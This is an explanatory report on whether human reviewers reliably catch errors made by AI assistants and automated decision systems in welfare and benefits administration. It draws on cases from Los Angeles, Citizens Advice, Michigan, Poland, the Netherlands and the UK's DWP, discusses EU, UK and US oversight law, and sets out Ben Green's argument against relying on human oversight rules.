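Many of the reasons students gave were superficial. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some rejected them as unnecessary without identifying the flaw. So the requirement to give reasons may have worked partly by making students pause, or by making them more inclined to leave the draft unchanged. But a caseworker who rejects the chatbot's answer about clinic fares still has to find another answer for the client.

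The students also did this only once, whereas a caseworker who has to justify dozens of answers a week may start pasting in the same sentence. Agencies might limit the requirement to consequential questions and ask for the rule and the fact about the client that support the answer. "Client is 67, so medical transportation counts" is harder to write without thinking than "seems correct". AlgorithmWatch's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* similarly recommends that staff treat every output as a first draft and show how they challenged or accepted it.

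### Answering before seeing the advice

People who answer before seeing the advice have their own opinion to compare it with. Tao and colleagues cite earlier research in which delaying an AI's suggestions, or showing them only on request, led people to adopt them more critically.

Answering before seeing advice doesn't necessarily make people stick to their first answer. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made a numerical forecast about a municipal task, received advice and then made a final forecast. When the advice came from two AI systems, they gave their own first forecast only about a third of the weight. Someone who began with 60 and saw two recommendations of 90 would typically end up near 80. All participants made a first forecast, so the experiment can't show whether doing so made them more independent.

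This remedy probably works best on questions that caseworkers know well. On hard questions, a caseworker who became attached to her first answer would often reject a correct AI suggestion.

Caseworkers could also compare their initial answers with the chatbot's to decide when to check the rule. Suppose a caseworker is right half the time and her chatbot 80% of the time, on questions with four options. If their errors are independent and each wrong option is equally likely, they will disagree on about 57 questions in 100. By looking up only those, she will check about 17 of the chatbot's 20 mistakes, compared with about 11 if she checked 57 questions at random. The real benefit would be smaller because people and chatbots tend to choose the same plausible wrong answers.

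A chatbot saves caseworkers little time or effort if they have to work out every answer before they see its suggestion.

### Review by a supervisor

At Citizens Advice, a British charity, a supervisor checks each answer from an AI assistant called Caddy before an adviser uses it. The charity's local offices in Greater Manchester developed Caddy with a British government AI team. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the steps. An adviser asks Caddy a question, and Caddy drafts an answer from trusted sources, which initially were only the government's website and the charity's own guidance. A supervisor then approves or rejects the draft and can add corrections or context. The adviser explains the approved answer to the client.

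The closest real-world test to benefit casework is a randomized trial of Caddy, an AI tool for advisers whose work includes questions about welfare benefits. DSIT's *Caddy*, a summary from the UK's technology department, reports initial results in which 80% of the tool's answers were good enough to pass to advisers without revision. Advisers who had the tool were twice as likely as others to say they felt confident about their advice, and 1.5 times as likely to resolve a client's issue.

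Supervisors approved 80% of Caddy's answers, but this doesn't show that 80% were correct, as Stanford Law School reports. A supervisor can approve a wrong answer or revise a correct one to make it clearer. To find out how often supervisors approve wrong answers, researchers would need to have independent experts check the approved answers, or include known mistakes and count how many the supervisors catch.

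The other results don't settle this either. The Los Angeles experiment showed that people's beliefs about a chatbot can be a poor match for its accuracy, so greater confidence among advisers isn't evidence of better advice. Whether a client's issue was resolved is better evidence, but a client who is wrongly told she doesn't qualify may also consider the matter closed. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that the trial compared advisers who had Caddy with a control group. That comparison can't separate the effect of supervision from the effect of the chatbot.

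A supervisor probably knows more of the rules than the adviser, but she sees the question as the adviser typed it. If the adviser left out the client's age, the supervisor could approve an answer about clinic fares that is correct for most people but wrong for this client.

Because Caddy's answers must be approved, advisers wait about four minutes for them. That is still faster than the ten minutes Stanford Law School gives for the old process of asking supervisors directly. Some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and Citizens Advice was considering this for experienced staff. This would remove the delay, but also the second opinion. Years of experience didn't predict better scores in Los Angeles, so an agency should test which advisers can catch mistakes before it lets them approve answers themselves.

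Citizens Advice also planned to build a bank of vetted answers that wouldn't need a new review each time. In SCVO's *Building Caddy*, published in March 2025, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice called supervisor review "a crucial safeguard" but expected to automate answers that were consistently correct. Experts could check these answers more thoroughly than a busy supervisor can. But any mistake they missed would reach every client who asked the same question, and a correct answer could become wrong if the law changed.

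### Assistants that decline to answer

Nava Labs instructs its chatbot to say that it doesn't know when its official sources don't contain the answer. According to Chen and colleagues, the chatbot may instead provide a link to the topic. This should prevent some guesses, but it won't help when the source contains the right rule and the chatbot gets it wrong.

If the assistant declined to answer more often, it would prevent more mistakes but also withhold many correct answers. In the simulation described in the first section, it would withhold about half of its correct answers and answer only about 40 questions in 100. Caseworkers would have to handle the other 60 without it, probably including many of the questions on which they most need help.

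How much harm a chatbot does by declining to answer depends on what happens next. If it passes the question to a supervisor or links to the right page of the manual, the client may only have to wait. If the caseworker has to guess, declining could do more harm than an imperfect suggestion, since caseworkers in Los Angeles gained most from correct suggestions on the questions they found hardest. None of the tests of Nava's chatbot measured how often it declined when it should have, or what caseworkers did afterwards.

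### Visible dates and training

Nava Labs reports that caseworkers in its pilot worried about outdated rules and wanted a "last updated" date on every answer. A date could help a caseworker notice, for example, that an answer about refugees' eligibility comes from a page written before the law changed in July 2025.

The date of a web page can mislead caseworkers about whether a rule is current. A recently edited page may still contain the old rule, and a caseworker who distrusts all old pages would reject some correct answers, because some rules haven't changed. Showing when the rule took effect and when someone last confirmed it would be more useful. Nava's pilot collected requests for dates but didn't test whether the dates helped caseworkers catch mistakes.

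There is just as little evidence that training helps. Chen and colleagues found that the chatbot's heaviest users worked at sites where staff took an active part in training, managers regularly encouraged them and colleagues supported them. Training may therefore go along with greater use, but this finding doesn't show that it makes people better at spotting mistakes. In Britain, the Money Advice Liaison Group's *MALG AI Fluency in Debt Advice Project* has funding to improve debt advisers' understanding, judgment and confidence in using AI, but it has no results yet.

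Training that teaches only caution would have the same drawback as a warning. A more promising approach is to have caseworkers practice on a mix of right and wrong suggestions and show them the correct rule after each one. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, quick feedback taught people to rely less on an advisor that had usually been wrong. Learning to do that is easier than spotting a good advisor's occasional mistake, so trainers should test caseworkers afterwards on new questions and count both the wrong suggestions they follow and the right ones they reject.

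## Can agencies and the law count on staff to correct a system's errors?

Agencies can't count on staff to correct a system's errors just because a person makes the final decision. Michigan later reversed 44% of the unemployment fraud findings that had gone through an investigator. In Poland, job-center staff changed fewer than 1 in 100 computer-assigned profiles. In both cases, and in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the agency's own rules and working conditions discouraged staff from correcting errors. The main laws on the subject require someone who can intervene, but not evidence that this person catches mistakes.

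### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without an investigator

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud among people claiming benefits. State law set penalties of 400%, according to the Associated Press (2017). The system issued many fraud findings without any staff involvement and passed other cases to an investigator.

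The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants hadn't appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Accounts of the scandal often give an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had upheld 1,462 of about 22,000 findings made by computer alone (Michigan Public, *Unemployment agency official reassigned after thousands wrongly accused of fraud*, 2017). It doesn't cover cases that investigators handled.

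The gap between 85% and 44% doesn't show how many errors investigators caught. The referred cases may have differed from the start, for example because those claimants had answered the agency's letters. The review also covered only findings of fraud, so it left out anyone an investigator had cleared.

The figures don't show how many wrong accusations investigators caught. If 85 of every 100 referred accusations were wrong, the same share as among the computer's own findings, and investigators cleared only people who had been wrongly accused, they would have had to clear about 73 of the 85 for 44% of the remaining findings to be wrong. But if only 44 of every 100 referred accusations were wrong to begin with, investigators may have cleared nobody. In either case, investigators let through about 9,900 findings that the state later reversed.

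Many of these errors came from a rule that staff also followed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the reversals made by the time the state had reviewed about half of the cases with staff involvement. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter.

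Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging her earnings over the quarter gives $500 a week for all 13 weeks, so she seems to have worked while claiming to be unemployed. An investigator who accepted this method would confirm the accusation, no matter how carefully they read the file. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

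In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and got information it hadn't had before. An investigator could perhaps have done the same the first time, but staff were busy. In a September 2014 report, the consulting firm CSG found that tasks from older cases made up 33% of the agency's workload and said it expected the backlog to continue, according to Government Technology.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud, so a reversal doesn't necessarily mean that the claimant should have kept the money. The distinction between overpayment and fraud matters for oversight because intent is hard to infer from wage records, and a person who talks to the claimant should judge it better than a computer can.

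### Why Polish counselors almost never changed a profile

In 2014, Poland's job centers began using a computer tool to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the tool took eight of its 24 answers from existing records. A counselor asked the remaining questions and chose the closest answer to each from a fixed list. About a third of people were placed in the third profile, which excluded them from most programs, and they had no right of appeal.

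Counselors could change the profile, and 49.3% had done so at least once, but they changed only 0.58% of all profiles. Nobody knows how many profiles were wrong. If one in ten were, counselors corrected at most 6% of the wrong profiles.

The counselors had little time to look for mistakes. Each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people in 2014. In December of that year, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question.

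Changing a profile also took more work than accepting it. The counselor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. The ministry could then check the decision. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and that they also feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Counselors had to defend any change themselves but could blame the computer for a wrong profile they had accepted.

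Requiring written reasons can help. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, students who had to give a written reason for accepting or rejecting a suggestion accepted fewer flawed ones. Poland, however, required a reason only for disagreeing with the computer, which made agreeing the easier choice.

The counselors don't seem to have simply trusted the computer. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centers called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. An outsider therefore couldn't infer from the 0.58% alone that the profiles were excellent or that staff believed they were.

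The override rate also misses much of what counselors did, because they could influence the result through the answers they entered. Homelessness wasn't among the 22 options on the list of obstacles to finding work, so some counselors chose "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. One strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Staff had considerable influence, but they didn't always use it to correct errors or help the client.

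Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, likewise found that practice varied. The ministry had designed the tool only to advise, but many clerks treated the profile it produced as final, while others used it as one part of a broader assessment.

### What Dutch officials knew about a flagged family

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, civil servants had to review flagged applications by hand but received no information about why a computer model had flagged them, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authorities introduced the model in 2013 to score applications by their risk of being inaccurate. It treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor.

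If officials had read that an applicant was flagged partly for not being Dutch, they could have objected. They saw only a high score, so they had to search the file for something wrong. The authorities accused parents of fraud over errors as small as a missing signature or a late payment of their own share of the childcare costs.

The authorities also had a financial reason not to clear people. They had to show that their fraud detection paid for itself by recovering enough money from alleged fraudsters, which was harder when a reviewer dropped a case. Amnesty International calls this requirement a perverse incentive to seize funds whether or not the accusations were correct.

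Even a careful reviewer might not have noticed the discrimination. Suppose one in five applications contains a small mistake, whatever the applicant's nationality, but the model mostly flags foreigners. Reviewers who check only flagged applications will find plenty of mistakes by foreigners, and the model will seem to be working. Someone has to compare flagged applications with a random sample of the others to discover the problem.

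Civil servants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiment rarely followed an algorithm's score, but they had written evidence against it in front of them. Dutch tax officials had less information for judging their model's flags. The model was also only one cause of the scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers. Rigid readings of the law, harsh debt collection and a failure to act on warnings from whistle-blowers and others caused much of the harm, so better reviews of the model's flags wouldn't have prevented all of it.

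### The UK's test on Universal Credit claims

In November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims to review. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department says staff will make all decisions, but researchers warn that the model could put some claimants at a disadvantage.

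DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives a target of 5,930 full-time agents for these reviews, drawn from the department and a contractor, and reports that agents had reviewed more than a million claims since 2022. Because these agents check the claim itself, they are more likely to find that a suspicion was unfounded than a Polish counselor with five minutes was to correct a profile.

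But correct decisions at the end of a review don't make the selection for review fair. Two groups might each have 1,000 claimants, with mistakes in 10% of claims. A model might then select 200 people from the first group and 100 from the second, doing no better than chance at finding the mistakes within each group. Even if reviewers decide every case correctly, 180 people with correct claims in the first group will have gone through a review, compared with 90 in the second. Reviewers couldn't see this difference from a single file.

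Financial pressure and workload, two of the obstacles from the other cases, could also arise here. The program aims to save £13.6 billion by March 2030. This isn't the same as requiring fraud detection to pay for itself, but it could make managers less pleased with reviews that change nothing. Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming ‘vulnerable’ claimants* (2026) reports a union's warning that understaffing at the department exposes vulnerable claimants to inappropriate sanctions and poor support, though the warning isn't specifically about the people who review claims.

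Outsiders have little information for checking the department's assurance. In October 2026, a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department doesn't use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. It included figures on savings, staffing and the overall level of fraud, but none of those the member had asked for. The reply is consistent with the test, since choosing a claim for review isn't the same as referring it for a fraud investigation.

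The record of an earlier model has a similar gap. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a system that assesses the risk of requests for advance payments. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP wrote that over three years agents had rejected about 7,000 requests that the model identified as high-risk. Without the number of high-risk requests that agents approved, nobody can calculate how often they disagreed with the model, let alone how often they were right to. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, who used the case to argue that departments must be open about such tools to win public confidence.

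### What the law requires

The most detailed rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits or to reduce or reclaim them. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, an agency that uses such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

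These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for benefit systems. For systems already on the market by then, public authorities generally have until August 2030 to comply.

The Act would help with some of the obstacles described above. A Dutch official who saw only a score probably could not have interpreted it correctly, and a counselor who fears her supervisor arguably lacks authority in practice. But Article 14 doesn't limit caseloads or set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Making overseers aware of automation bias may not help much either, since general warnings about AI have had little effect in tests.

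Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions rather than the design of systems. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law. Under the first two exceptions, people can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

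An agency could try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve whatever the computer produces. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

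By that reasoning, profiles that staff leave unchanged 99.4% of the time could count as automated decisions even though a counselor accepts each one. But the ruling was about two separate companies, so it doesn't settle how courts should treat an agency's own staff.

An override rate also measures how heavily people rely on a score, but not how wisely. Ruth, the hypothetical caseworker who rejects 20 suggestions in 100 at random, would look far more independent than the Polish counselors. A court or regulator that looked only at her override rate might conclude that her oversight was meaningful, although she can't tell wrong suggestions from right ones.

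The UK has since changed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, and agencies have more freedom to make such decisions if they provide safeguards. DWP gives an assurance that staff make every decision. If their involvement is meaningful, those decisions are not solely automated and the rules for such decisions do not apply.

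In the United States, the White House budget office set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in an April 2025 memo, M-25-21. Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. This applies whether or not a person oversees the system, so an agency can't avoid the rules by adding a reviewer. The agency must test a high-impact system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Officials can waive these requirements in some circumstances.

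The memo governs federal agencies, so it doesn't directly cover a state unemployment office or a nonprofit in Los Angeles. Like Article 14, it requires training and oversight without specifying how often staff must catch the system's mistakes.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, some insist that a person keep the final say, and others demand that the person's involvement be meaningful. His argument can be set out in five steps:

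1. Governments rely on human oversight to protect people from an algorithm's mistakes and biases.
2. This protection works only if the overseers can recognize bad output and correct it.
3. Research suggests that people can't do this reliably. They follow wrong advice, override right advice and sometimes add biases of their own.
4. The rules therefore don't provide the protection they promise.
5. They still make flawed tools seem safe enough to adopt, and they let agencies and vendors shift the blame for mistakes to front-line staff.

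He concludes that an agency shouldn't be able to justify a risky tool by pointing to the person who supervises it.

The second step is hard to dispute if the purpose of oversight is accuracy, but people can want a human decision-maker for other reasons. A claimant may want to explain her situation to someone who can respond, or to know who is answerable for the result. Those reasons would hold even if people and computers made equally many mistakes. But they don't justify a policy that is supposed to catch errors, and a counselor with 20 seconds per question has little time to listen to a claimant.

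The third step has the most evidence but also the clearest exceptions. Caseworkers in Los Angeles followed most of the wrong suggestions they saw, and European professionals followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. But child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County didn't rely only on distorted risk scores, probably because they had other evidence, and the students who had to write down their reasons rejected more flawed suggestions without rejecting more sound ones. People often fail to oversee algorithms well, but how often depends on what they know and what the task requires of them, so it is too strong to conclude that they lack the ability.

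*How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish tool, argues that research has focused on people's mental limitations and neglected the setting they work in. It finds that policy, organization, professional factors and technology all affect how well front-line staff can oversee a system. The Polish evidence above fits this view, since many job centers disliked the tool and their counselors still left its results unchanged. This matters for policy because better working conditions wouldn't help much if staff failed to correct errors only because of human psychology.

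Green could answer that the setting is unlikely to improve. Agencies often buy a tool because they have too few staff, and thorough checking uses up the time the tool was supposed to save. An agency that has enough staff to examine every case properly may not need the tool, unless the tool improves that examination.

### Do oversight rules make bad tools look safe?

Michigan offers some support for Green's final step. After the scandal, the state barred the agency from finding fraud without human verification, the Associated Press reported in January 2017. At the time, the state was still reviewing the fraud findings that had involved staff, and it later reversed 44% of them. Legislators adopted human verification as the remedy before anyone knew how well it had worked.

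Still, the new law may have been a clear improvement, and a defender of oversight rules could fairly say that imperfect checking is better than none. The state reversed 85% of the computer-only findings, and requiring a person to look at each case would at least slow down a system that could generate accusations against thousands of people at once.

Green isn't proposing to leave the computer in charge, since an agency can also decide not to use the tool, or to fix it first. In Michigan, dropping the wage-averaging rule would have prevented more wrong accusations than asking investigators to be more alert. A rule requiring verification may convince people that the problem is under control and keep them from asking whether the method is sound.

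It is hard to show that this happens often. None of these cases shows what the agency would have done if it couldn't have pointed to its staff. The assurances from the Polish ministry and DWP show that officials use human involvement to defend a tool, but not that the defense persuades anyone. In Poland the defense eventually failed. According to AlgorithmWatch, state auditors found the tool ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The Constitutional Court then ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have defined what data the tool used, and the government decided to scrap it by December 2019.

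The evidence on blame is also mixed. Polish counselors feared consequences for themselves, as Green would expect. But in Michigan the head of the unemployment agency lost their job, and in the Netherlands the whole cabinet resigned. These were statewide or national scandals, so they may be exceptions. When one claimant wins an appeal, the caseworker may be the only person who has to explain the wrong decision.

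Alon-Barkat and Busuioc discuss a "moral buffer", in which people feel less responsible because an automated system seems to be in charge. If managers rely on the caseworker to catch errors and the caseworker assumes the managers have tested the system, nobody may be checking it. Their experiments didn't measure feelings of responsibility, so the moral buffer remains a theory about public officials.

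### Proof before reliance

Green proposes a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only if they approved it.

This would require DWP, for example, to publish more than a statement that staff make every decision. It would have to show how often reviewers clear people whom the model wrongly selected, and whether the model selects some groups more often than their error rates justify. Monitoring the reviewers can't answer the second question, so the department would also need to review a random sample of claims.

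The Colorado trial of software for unemployment adjudicators shows that such tests can be run without putting claimants at risk, since staff worked on old claims. But they may be too difficult for ordinary agencies. Magesh and colleagues chose Colorado partly because it had a secure computing environment and managers willing to give up staff time, and many agencies have neither. The trial also didn't count how many errors people caught, which a test of oversight would have to do.

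The UK Home Office removed faulty asylum interview summaries from its pilot. That was sensible if the aim was to protect applicants, but it meant the pilot couldn't show whether officials would have noticed the faults. A separate exercise with old interviews could have tested this safely.

If staff catch 80% of wrong suggestions, an agency needs only about 60 of them to measure that rate to within 10 percentage points, ignoring differences between individual workers. An assistant that is right 95% of the time would make 60 mistakes in about 1,200 answers. It is much quicker to collect known mistakes, mix them with right answers, as the Los Angeles researchers did, and count how often staff reject each.

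A more serious objection is that people may behave differently in a test. They know someone is watching, have no clients waiting, and haven't yet spent a year with a system that is nearly always right. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that even a carefully designed trial environment can't anticipate everything, and they favor introducing tools gradually. Agencies could also keep testing after launch by adding a few known errors to the ordinary workload, as long as someone catches any that staff miss before they affect a client.
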